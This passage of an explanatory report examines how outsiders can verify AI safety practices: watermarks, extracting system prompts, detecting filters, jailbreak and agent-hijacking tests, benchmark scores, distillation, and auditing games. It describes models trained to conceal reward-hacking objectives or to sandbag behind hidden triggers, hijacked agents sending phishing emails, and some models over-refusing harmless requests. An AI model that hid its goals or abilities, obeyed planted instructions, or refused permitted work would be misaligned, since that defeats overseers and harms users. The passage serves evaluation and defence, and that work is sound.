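These percentages give every product equal weight, so ChatGPT counts as much as a little-known phone app. The share of all AI-made images with a mark could be much higher or lower than 38%. Two images per system is also a small sample, since five systems marked some images and not others. The researchers had to rely on documentation for private watermarks. Meta, for example, says it uses an invisible watermark but has not released the model that detects it.

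### The EU's marking duty

The audit took place before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began requiring providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026), and that deadline has now passed, so they must comply too. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

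The Act makes it more likely that a product marks its output, but not that it uses a watermark, because metadata, fingerprints and logs can also count towards compliance. The Act requires methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) found that no existing method for text met all four standards.

The newest figures on uptake are counts of promises and labels. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) reports that about 190 companies and organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking and labelling by the end of July.

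Platforms matter too, since a mark in a file does little for the public if the platform deletes it or doesn't show it. TikTok says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-made, using creators' disclosures, detection systems and marks in the files. Meta says it adds an "AI info" label when it detects a standard signal or a user discloses that AI was involved. These are the companies' own accounts rather than audits. TikTok's total doesn't show what share of AI-made videos has a label, or how many labels came from marks rather than creators.

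An outsider could audit a platform by uploading files with known marks, checking whether a label appears, then downloading the files and testing them again. The audit should include both metadata and invisible watermarks, because a platform could strip one and preserve the other.

### Which companies use watermarks?

The table combines the watermarking evidence in FLI's summer 2026 index with later reports. For images from xAI and Mistral, it also includes the results of the 2025 audit.

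| Company | Text, June 2026 | Images | Reported since June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | n/a | Text watermark in new Claude models; signed metadata in image files |
| OpenAI | No | Metadata, no watermark | SynthID for images; promise to extend marking to text |
| Google DeepMind | SynthID | SynthID | n/a |
| Meta | None found | Visible labels, invisible watermark and metadata | n/a |
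| xAI | None found | Metadata | n/a |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Legal duty to label | Legal duty to label | n/a |
| Mistral | None found | Signed metadata | n/a |

The OpenAI entry shows how quickly this evidence goes out of date. FLI credited the company only with metadata on images, but in August *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reported that OpenAI had adopted Google's SynthID for images. OpenAI has also promised to extend its marking to text under the EU code, according to ETV Bharat's *How AI-Generated Text Can Be Detected Using Invisible Watermarks* (2026).

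The Future of Life Institute (FLI) bases its entries for the three Chinese companies on a legal duty, not on tests. The labelling rules it describes cover where the label appears, what it says and how visible or audible it is. A text could carry such a label without any hidden pattern in its words, so FLI's "Yes" for these companies means something different from its "Yes" for Google. Visible labels would also be much easier to check, because a tester would only have to use the products.

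Anthropic's claim is probably true, especially now that the law requires marking. Outsiders have confirmed its statement that the text contains no hidden characters, but they can't check its assurance that the watermark doesn't identify users. Anthropic could give each customer a different key and trace a text by checking which key matches. Nemecek and colleagues note that no outside test could distinguish this from a single shared key.

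### System prompts and separate filters

A few other practices leave traces that outsiders can look for, although none comes with a test as precise as a watermark detector.

One such technique is the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a user's conversation. Some developers publish theirs, and FLI praises Anthropic for doing so. Testers can try to get the model to repeat its instructions and compare the result with the published text. A long word-for-word match is strong evidence that the product uses that prompt, provided the model hasn't memorised the published version or found it through web search. If nothing has been published, testers can repeat the attempt in separate conversations, since an invented prompt tends to vary more than a real one. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the developer may have updated the prompt or use different ones in different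 products. Even a perfect match shows only what the developer told the model to do.

Separate filters on inputs and outputs can also give themselves away. The clearest sign is an API response that explicitly reports that a filter blocked the request. Other signs are less direct:

- The same fixed message appears whatever the topic, language or style of the request.
- A block arrives faster than the model normally starts to answer.
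- The model starts a normal answer, which then disappears or stops halfway.
- The product blocks a request that the same open-weight model answers on a tester's own computer.

Each of these four signs has other possible causes. A developer can train a model to refuse in fixed wording, network delays vary, and a technical fault can cut an answer short. The comparison with an open-weight model is the most informative of the four, but the company's version may have a different system prompt or additional training. If several signs appear together and recur over many requests, it is fairly safe to conclude that the product uses a separate filter.

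Showing that a product has no filter is much harder. A filter may send a request to a more cautious model or flag it for staff without telling the user, and a developer can make its filter's message look like a refusal from the model. A simple version of this problem arose in the image audit when some systems rejected the Trump prompt, because the rejection could have come from the image model, a list of banned names or a separate filter.

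## Comparative red-teaming across model families

Several groups send the same harmful requests to models from different developers and compare how often each model complies. Testers can count refusals even when they can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. The results depend heavily on how the testers set up the comparison.

### How testers calculate success rates

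Testers choose the same set of requests for every model and decide how many times, and by what methods, to try each one. A grader, usually another AI model, then decides which answers count as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of answers judged harmful.

Small differences between two rates often mean nothing. Suppose testers send 100 requests to each of two models and get 8 harmful answers from model A and 14 from model B. With *p* as the success rate and *n* as the number of requests, an approximate 95% interval is:

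p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The intervals are about 3% to 13% for A and 7% to 21% for B. They overlap, and the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +15 percentage points, so the models could well be equally safe. With 1,000 requests and the same two rates, the interval for the difference would be about 3 to 9 points, and B would clearly be weaker.

Testers can learn more from the same 100 requests by comparing how the models responded to each one. Suppose B gave in to the same eight requests as A and to six others. If the models were equally weak, each of those six differences would be like a coin toss, and six tosses all land on the same side only about 3% of the time. This would be fairly good evidence that B is weaker. Readers who see only the totals can't make this comparison.

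The amount of effort matters even more. An attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt will probably succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The number of attempts a tester makes per request can change both a model's measured attack success rate and its ranking against other models. Suppose each attempt on model C has an independent 2% chance of success on any request, while model D always answers one request in ten and never answers the others. On the first attempt, C looks five times safer. From the sixth attempt on, C has the higher success rate, and after 100 attempts the rates are 87% for C and 10% for D. C's developer could therefore truthfully report a rate of 2% while an outside tester reports 87%.

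Grading errors also distort scores, and the relative distortion is largest for well-protected models. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and the grader catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the recorded successes are errors. The same grader would turn a true rate of 94% into about 85%, and that model would still look poorly protected.

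### Scores on public benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected results from four sets of safety benchmarks in May 2026:

- HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests. They cover resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's refusals), simple harmful requests, hostile conversations, social bias, and the balance between being helpful and being harmless.
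- AIR-Bench contains 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories, drawn from government regulations and company policies. The score is the share of requests that the model appropriately refuses.
- TrustLLM uses more than 30 datasets to score truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness.
- The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, runs a dashboard with six tests. They include attacks on AI agents, hazardous questions about virology, and lying under pressure.

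The table gives the averages that FLI published. The last column shows its reviewers' grade for each company's written safety framework.

| Company and model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | Safety Frameworks grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B- |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C+ |
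| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | D |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | D- |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | F |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

Mistral ranks last on all four benchmarks, and Anthropic and OpenAI rank in the top four on each. The other companies' rankings depend largely on the benchmark. For example, Z.ai ranks first on AIR-Bench and sixth on HELM Safety.

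Some of the averages are unreliable. Gemini scored 0.00 on HELM Safety's bias test, which offers three answers to each question, so guessing would score about 0.33. The test accepts only exact matches, so Gemini probably answered in the wrong format. Its published average of 0.87 excludes that zero, but Mistral's average includes a 0.14 on the same test, which is also below chance. If we drop the bias test from every average, Mistral rises to about 0.81, Z.ai falls to last place with about 0.77, and Gemini drops from joint fourth to sixth.

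Gemini's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 must be a mistake, because it is lower than all four risk-group scores it combines, which range from 0.81 to 0.85. A plain average of the four would be about 0.83.

Z.ai's results may show a different problem. A model can do well on AIR-Bench by refusing almost everything, because the benchmark contains only requests that a model should refuse. XSTest, which is part of HELM Safety, checks whether a model also helps with harmless requests, some of which sound dangerous. GLM-5.1 scored 0.46 on it, while no other model scored below 0.75. Together, the AIR-Bench and XSTest results suggest that GLM-5.1 refuses too much. But it also had the lowest score on the simple harmful requests, where refusing is the right answer, so over-refusal can't be the whole explanation.

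The most striking differences are in virology. Experts reviewed a set of difficult questions and marked those that a model should refuse because the answers could be misused. Lower scores are better on the dashboard, so each score is presumably the percentage of these questions that the model answered. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3 and Grok 4.3 scored 43.9. GPT-5.5 scored 84.0, although it refused nearly everything in HELM Safety's jailbreak test. The other five models scored between 98.4 and 100. Evidently, a model can be very good at recognising openly malicious requests and still answer an expert's question about a dangerous virus.

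The dashboard's average obscures this because it also covers things such as how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy on academic questions, which is useful to know but has little to do with safeguards.

HELM Safety may also be getting too easy for its scores to distinguish the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98. Public test questions also make comparison harder, because a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a model may recognise them as a test.

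A fifth benchmark, AILuminate, comes from the industry consortium MLCommons. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation, and grades systems on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". It has separate tests for ordinary use and deliberate jailbreaks.

The benchmark rated most systems "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use. Nearly every system scored lower under jailbreak attempts, some by a full grade or more. Stanford HAI reproduces the jailbreak results with numbers in place of model names because that part of the benchmark is still a trial version. Readers can therefore see that jailbreaks work across the industry, but not which developers' safeguards resist them best.

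### The American government's comparisons

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has compared several Chinese models with American ones.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Chance can't explain this 86-point gap, because even with only 30 requests per side, the margin of error would be about 13 points.

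CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. A company choosing a model would also want to know the underlying rates, because a ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

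CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compared the newest version of Z.ai's open-weight model with American models and other Chinese models. The results were more mixed this time.

| Test | Size | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious requests about cyberattacks | 30 requests, with and without the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most requests in both cases |
| Developing software exploits as an agent | 10 tasks, up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
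| Sensitive biology questions | Not stated | Complied less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones |
| Hijacking with public attacks | 4 malicious tasks delivered by 3 routes, using the best of 31 attacks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with attacks tailored to the model | 1 malicious task, 5 independent runs | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |

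GLM-5.2 refused when a request stated a malicious purpose, but it helped develop exploits when the task came without one. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark. GLM-5.2's safeguards against cyberattacks would look strong to a reader who saw only CAISI's 30 requests and nonexistent to one who saw only SaferAI's tasks.

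The biology result also shows that GLM's first place on AIR-Bench doesn't mean it reliably refuses hazardous biology questions. FLI's figure is for the previous version, GLM-5.1, but that model also answered nearly all the hazardous virology questions. Many of AIR-Bench's risk categories, such as defamation and privacy, are unrelated to weapons.

In its hijacking test, CAISI selected the best public attack for each model on one set of scenarios and then measured its success on another. Using the same scenarios for both would make a lucky attack look better than it is. If 30 jailbreaks each had a true success rate of 10% and were tried on 30 requests with independent results, the best of them would appear to work about 22% of the time. CAISI also scored how much relevant detail each answer contained, because a jailbroken model may comply without giving a useful answer. Jailbreaks often made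 GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

The samples are small, though. A model that refuses a quarter of exploit tasks would still refuse none in a sample of ten about 6% of the time. For biology, CAISI graded whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct.

A later test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive cyber operations. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

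The institutes had switched off the American companies' separate filters to measure the models' full capabilities. The results therefore show that Kimi K3 was less capable and that its safeguards failed, but not how the American safeguards would have performed on the same tasks.

### Expert time and tests by a rival

A list of public jailbreaks may not reveal differences between the best-protected products, because every attack on it fails. UK AISI has used another measure, the time its experts need to find a working attack. This is closer to what safeguards do in practice, since few are unbreakable and they help mostly by making attacks harder.

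Timing how long experts take to defeat a product's safeguards can reveal differences that a fixed set of public jailbreaks misses. For example, if 30 public jailbreaks all fail against two products, both score 0%. If the same experts then need 2 hours to defeat one and 20 hours to defeat the other, the second is clearly better protected.

Expert time is hard to compare because one team may be more skilled than another, and the same team gets faster as it learns from earlier products. If the experts give up after 40 hours, the result is "more than 40", which can't go into an ordinary average.

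The number of hours testers need to break a developer's safeguards also depends on their access. According to the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, details of how its monitoring system works, its policy on biological content, and the chains of thought of its monitoring models. Experts with that much information should break through sooner than experts with an ordinary account, so ranking developers by hours could penalise those that help testers most. Hours are easiest to interpret when the same team tests two successive products from one developer with the same access.

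In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published findings from running some of their internal safety tests on the other's released models. A rival has the skill to find flaws and little reason to hide them. A developer also can't have trained its models to pass a rival's internal tests, because it hasn't seen them.

The arrangement has its own weaknesses. A company designs its internal tests around problems it already knows about and has probably tried to fix in its own models, so those models have an advantage when a rival's models take the same tests. The two companies also relaxed some safeguards external to the models for the exercise, so the results concern the models more than the products customers use. And with only two participants, the exercise couldn't show how the rest of the industry would compare.

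### Why the same model can get different results

The most serious problem with comparisons of Chinese and American models is that testers often compared a model on its own with a product. In its 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, with any filters their developers had added, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

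Including a hosted service's filter in the test can change how companies rank. Suppose company E's model complies with 60% of harmful requests, but a filter in its hosted service stops 90% of the harmful answers. Company F's model complies with 10% and has no filter. Company F does better when the models are tested alone, but company E does better when the hosted services are tested, because only 6% of harmful requests get a harmful answer.

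| | Model alone | Hosted product |
|---|---|---|
| Company E | 60% | 6% |
| Company F | 10% | 10% |

If testers run both models themselves, developer E's model looks six times worse than developer F's, but if they use the hosted products, E's looks better. If they compare E's model without its filter to F's hosted product, attacks succeed 60% of the time on E's and 10% on F's, but the comparison doesn't test E's filter.

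CAISI's choice is still reasonable for its own purpose, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets it without Z.ai's filters. Since attackers can also retrain an open-weight model, CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. But finding out which safeguards Z.ai deploys also requires testing Z.ai's own service.

The 2025 results for DeepSeek raise the same question. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights locally rather than through the companies' services. That could be true of DeepSeek, but not of GPT-5 or Claude, whose weights are not public. Missing filters probably don't explain the whole gap, because one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight. If the American models' 8% is a simple average over all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the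 requests, still far below DeepSeek's 94%.

AILuminate's results for Mistral may reflect the same distinction. Mistral Large received a "Very Good" rating when MLCommons tested it with outside guardrails. FLI reports that a later version refused only 40% of AIR-Bench requests. The versions and the questions differ, so guardrails may not be the main reason for the gap, but a buyer who read only one of these results would get a very different impression of the company than a buyer who read only the other.

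A model's score can differ even between two runs of the same benchmark. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points, on ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in developing software exploits. About two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI gave it 24%. The difference is small, but it's larger than the stated margin, which covers chance variation and not changes in the set-up.

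Rankings can also change with the language tested. Stanford HAI describes an Arabic version of HELM with seven benchmarks, including one on safety issues specific to the region. A regional model, LLM-X, averaged 0.86, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.82 and GPT-5.1 at 0.81. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and grammar, so these scores don't show that LLM-X has better safeguards. But a developer that does its refusal training mainly in English may leave speakers of other languages with less protection, and an English benchmark wouldn't detect this. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, repeated the Chinese government's talking points more often in Chinese than in English.

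The Arabic benchmark also involves a conflict of interest, because the company that makes LLM-X helped develop it. The scores may still be accurate, but a company that helps choose the questions may favour the kind its model answers well, even without meaning to.

CAISI's sponsor also has a clear interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and the DeepSeek results appeared with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more restrained, cautioning in a disclaimer quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that the measurements have known "methodological limitations" and do not establish that any model is better than another.

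A sponsor can influence a comparison without falsifying any numbers, by choosing which models to compare, which risks to test and which figures to announce. The 94% and the 8% may both be accurate, but running one side without its developer's filters widens the gap between them. However, CAISI also reported that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2 and that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, findings it would have had reason to leave out if its aims had been purely political.

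ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes Chinese tests run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 models, two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Z.ai. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk. CAICT was evidently willing to criticise Chinese models, but it published most results without naming the models, so outsiders can't compare its findings with CAISI's. If both governments named the models and tested the same hosted products, readers could check whether each judged the other country's companies more harshly.

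### Do better-governed companies have safer models?

FLI's figures give a rough answer. The table shows how closely each benchmark's ranking of the eight companies matches their ranking by FLI's Safety Frameworks grades. These grades make a fairer comparison than FLI's Current Harms grades, which already take the benchmarks into account. The rank correlation is the same one used before, and tied companies get the average of their ranks.

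| Benchmark | All eight companies | Without Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| HELM Safety | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| TrustLLM | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Companies with better frameworks tend to have better test results, but much of the pattern depends on Mistral, which is at or near the bottom on every measure. Correcting Gemini's impossible AIR-Bench average would raise the last row to 0.44 and 0.19. As with the scorecards, the small number of companies makes these figures unstable. The benchmarks also agree only moderately with each other, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.47 to 0.77.

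Alibaba has the clearest mismatch between benchmark results and published safety practices. Its model has the highest score on HELM Safety and the second highest on TrustLLM, and FLI called its benchmark performance stronger than expected. But it has published no safety framework, and its grade in that domain is a D-.

This has several possible explanations. Alibaba may have good internal procedures that it hasn't published. It may have put its effort into the kinds of refusals that benchmarks measure and Chinese regulators look for. Or it may have trained its model on public test questions, which a private test set would help reveal.

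The mismatch is also smaller than it first appears. Safety frameworks mainly concern severe risks such as biological weapons, and Alibaba's model answered almost all of the virology questions, for a score of 99.5. Its average on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, where lower scores are better, looks better than it should because it has no result for attacks on agents, a test on which most companies did badly. If it had matched Z.ai's score on that test, its average would have risen from 56.3 to 59.6, moving it from fifth place to sixth.

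Google DeepMind has the opposite mismatch. Its framework grade is third-best, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 99.5 on virology and was hijacked or misused in 68% of the agent tests, compared with 41.5% for GPT-5.5 and 44.5% for Claude. Google's framework could be sound and still permit these results, since many framework promises are conditional. The testers may also have used a version of Gemini without some of the filters in Google's consumer products.

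xAI's results are the strangest. Its framework grade is a D, yet Grok 4.3 answered fewer than half of the virology questions, almost as few as Claude, and did the least gratuitous harm of any model in a set of text adventure games. Attacks on Grok as an agent succeeded about 90% of the time, however. A benchmark made of text questions also can't detect failures such as the sexualised images behind xAI's F for Current Harms.

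One of FLI's reviewers described passing these benchmarks as clearing "basic functionality". That fairly describes the simpler tests, on which most companies score above 0.9, but not the virology questions or the attacks on agents, which most models failed. Those two tests are also the most relevant to the severe risks that safety frameworks address. A buyer or regulator would learn more from those two scores than from any of the four averages.

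## Why model behaviour rarely identifies the method behind it

Alibaba's good benchmark scores could reflect careful safety work or training on the test questions. This is an identification problem. Several causes would produce the same observation, so repeating the observation doesn't help distinguish them. If two methods each make a model refuse 95% of dangerous questions, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 after one refusal or a thousand.

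One method can also produce different behaviour, depending on how well a developer applies it. A data filter that misses too many documents leaves the model with much of the knowledge the developer wanted to remove. When a model answers a dangerous question, an outsider can't tell from the answer whether the developer skipped filtering or did it badly.

### Four explanations for a missing answer

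Suppose a tester asks a model about a dangerous virus and gets nothing useful. The developer may have filtered the topic out of the training data, trained the model to refuse, or placed a separate filter on its output. The model may also be too weak to give a useful answer. Telling each pair of explanations apart requires its own test. Several of these tests involve fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further.

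| Explanations to separate | Test | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered data or refusal training | Fine-tune on harmless text and ask again; suppressed knowledge may return, but missing knowledge won't | Fine-tuning |
| Filtered data or output filter | Ask with the filter switched off; only the model with unfiltered data can answer | A version without the filter |
| Filtered data or inability | Ask about harmless neighbouring topics, which a weak model won't know either | Black-box, plus the training data to be sure |
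| Refusal training or output filter | Ask with the filter switched off; the trained model still refuses | A version without the filter |
| Refusal training or inability | Try jailbreaks, or fine-tune on a few correct answers; a weak model still can't answer | Black-box for jailbreaks, otherwise fine-tuning |
| Output filter or inability | Ask with the filter switched off; a weak model still can't answer | A version without the filter |

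A tester with only black-box access can still make some progress, for example by asking an "open-book" question, which includes a passage containing the answer. Filtered training data can't stop a model from using the passage, but refusal training or an output filter should still interfere. In an invented example, each explanation starts with a probability of 25%. The model then answers the open-book question and does well on ordinary biology.

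| Explanation | Chance of answering open-book | Probability after that answer | Chance of doing well on ordinary biology | Probability after both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered data | 90% | 56% | 80% | 76% |
| Refusal training | 10% | 6% | 90% | 9% |
| Output filter | 10% | 6% | 90% | 9% |
| Inability | 50% | 31% | 10% | 5% |

The calculation assumes that only one explanation is true, but developers often combine safeguards. A model with both filtered data and refusal training would probably refuse the open-book question, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the developer used only refusal training.

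### What happened when researchers knew the method

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built the models themselves, so they knew which method explained each model's behaviour. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. They then took a model trained on the ordinary data and applied "circuit-breaking", which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Like refusal training, this technique tries to suppress knowledge that the model already has.

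Circuit-breaking and filtering gave similar results when the researchers used only prompts. Both greatly reduced the models' scores on questions about biological threats and barely affected other knowledge. Circuit-breaking worked slightly better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering worked slightly better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

Two further tests distinguished the methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit-breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge. The filtered models answered open-book questions well, while the circuit-broken models did poorly even when the answer was provided. A filtered model with circuit-breaking added also did poorly on the open-book questions, so that test alone would not have revealed the filtering.

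A stronger attack doesn't always make a better test. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on texts about biological threats and then asked open-book questions, the attack succeeded against every model, so the results no longer showed which safeguard a model had.

Poorly designed questions can also mislead. On the public version of the biology test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. A tester could mistake such shortcuts for knowledge and conclude that the developer hadn't filtered its data. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

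They also had what outsiders usually lack, a similar model trained on unfiltered data for comparison.

Output filters pose a different difficulty. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) defines the task as checking, through queries alone, whether a product uses a particular filter on its inputs or outputs. This suits products built with a known filter, but if the developer built its own in private, a tester has no candidate to check. A filter's failure to block something can also be ambiguous. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) includes filters that accept only text, so the test software removes images before calling them. The researchers know these filters never received the images, but an outsider testing somebody else's filter couldn't tell whether it never received an image or received it and let it through.

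### Copying behaviour from another developer's model

A developer can train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. The student may then behave safely because another company trained the teacher well.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model's safety improved by 25.3% after training on data from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, although its reasoning got worse. Someone who tested only the finished model could easily credit DeepSeek with the improvement.

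Copying doesn't reliably make a model safer, though. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a student model only on a medical model's answers and then gave it 50 harmful medical prompts. The student answered 43 of them unsafely, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the student's base model. *DART* (2026) also found that a student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the limits that kept the teacher's answers safe.

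Training details also affect a model's behaviour. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken a student model's refusals, and that the prompt template, the fixed format around each training example, can weaken them further. Two developers could therefore distil from the same teacher model and get noticeably different behaviour.

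A student model can also learn some safe behaviours and overdo others. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a distilled model leaked private information in about 50% of cases under one kind of attack, compared with 97% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model. But it refused 32% of harmless prompts in a test of ethical judgement, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary model.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) offers a partial explanation for these mixed results. Its teacher models refused whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Student models trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on the full word probabilities could inherit much more. Broader behaviour, such as benchmark performance, passed to students even through sequences of numbers. A company that copies a rival usually has only the rival's text, so it may be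 more likely to acquire general habits than narrow, conditional ones.

Traits can also spread through data that seems unrelated to them, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, ask it to write number sequences, and remove any that hint at owls. They then train a student model on the rest and compare it with a student whose teacher wasn't given that instruction. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which students acquired their teachers' traits this way. The teacher and student start from the same model, so the experiment is probably more relevant to a developer that trains new models on its older models' outputs than to one that trains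 on a rival's.

A developer that trains its model (the student) to copy the refusals of another company's model (the teacher) doesn't also acquire the expert reviews and dangerous-capability tests behind those refusals. The student's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of its developer's own safety work, and any bad behaviour is equally weak evidence about the company that made the teacher.

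### Audits of models with known secrets

Auditing games test how much investigators can discover. One team gives a model a hidden behaviour, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal that objective. Three of the four human teams found the objective.

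In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied the harder task of telling a model that hides an ability from one that lacks it. Researchers from UK AISI and other organisations prepared five models and trained two of them to imitate a much weaker model on certain tasks unless a hidden trigger appeared in the input. The other three were honest, but two of those had distracting habits, such as switching languages partway through an answer.

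The auditors first had 160 person-hours to examine the five models with prompts, transcripts and probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity). They classified only one model correctly and suspected all three honest ones. Cedar was hiding abilities on many tasks, but the auditors mistook this for weakness and wrote that it was the only model they would deploy. They also put the probability that a model called Yew was hiding something at 95%, though Yew was just a small, weak model with extra layers that did nothing.

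They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. This time they classified two of the five correctly, including Cedar, whose scores rose sharply after training on a single correct example. When the researchers tried that method more widely, it restored the full abilities of both deceptive models, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score after fine-tuning is useful evidence of a hidden ability but doesn't prove there is one.

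The game can't show how often auditors would fail in practice. It involved one auditing team and a handful of models, which the researchers had built to fool the auditors.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the experiment many times. They gave each of 56 versions of a Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

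| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
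| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools work with black-box access, but only if the user can control the raw format of the input, which a chat application doesn't allow. The 35.5% figure is therefore a better guide to what someone could discover through an ordinary chat window.

The training method also had a large effect on how often the tools succeeded. Their average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The researchers had trained the easiest group on documents describing the behaviour, and the hardest on example conversations, with a stronger method to stop the models disclosing the behaviour. If an auditor finds nothing, the developer may just have used the second approach.

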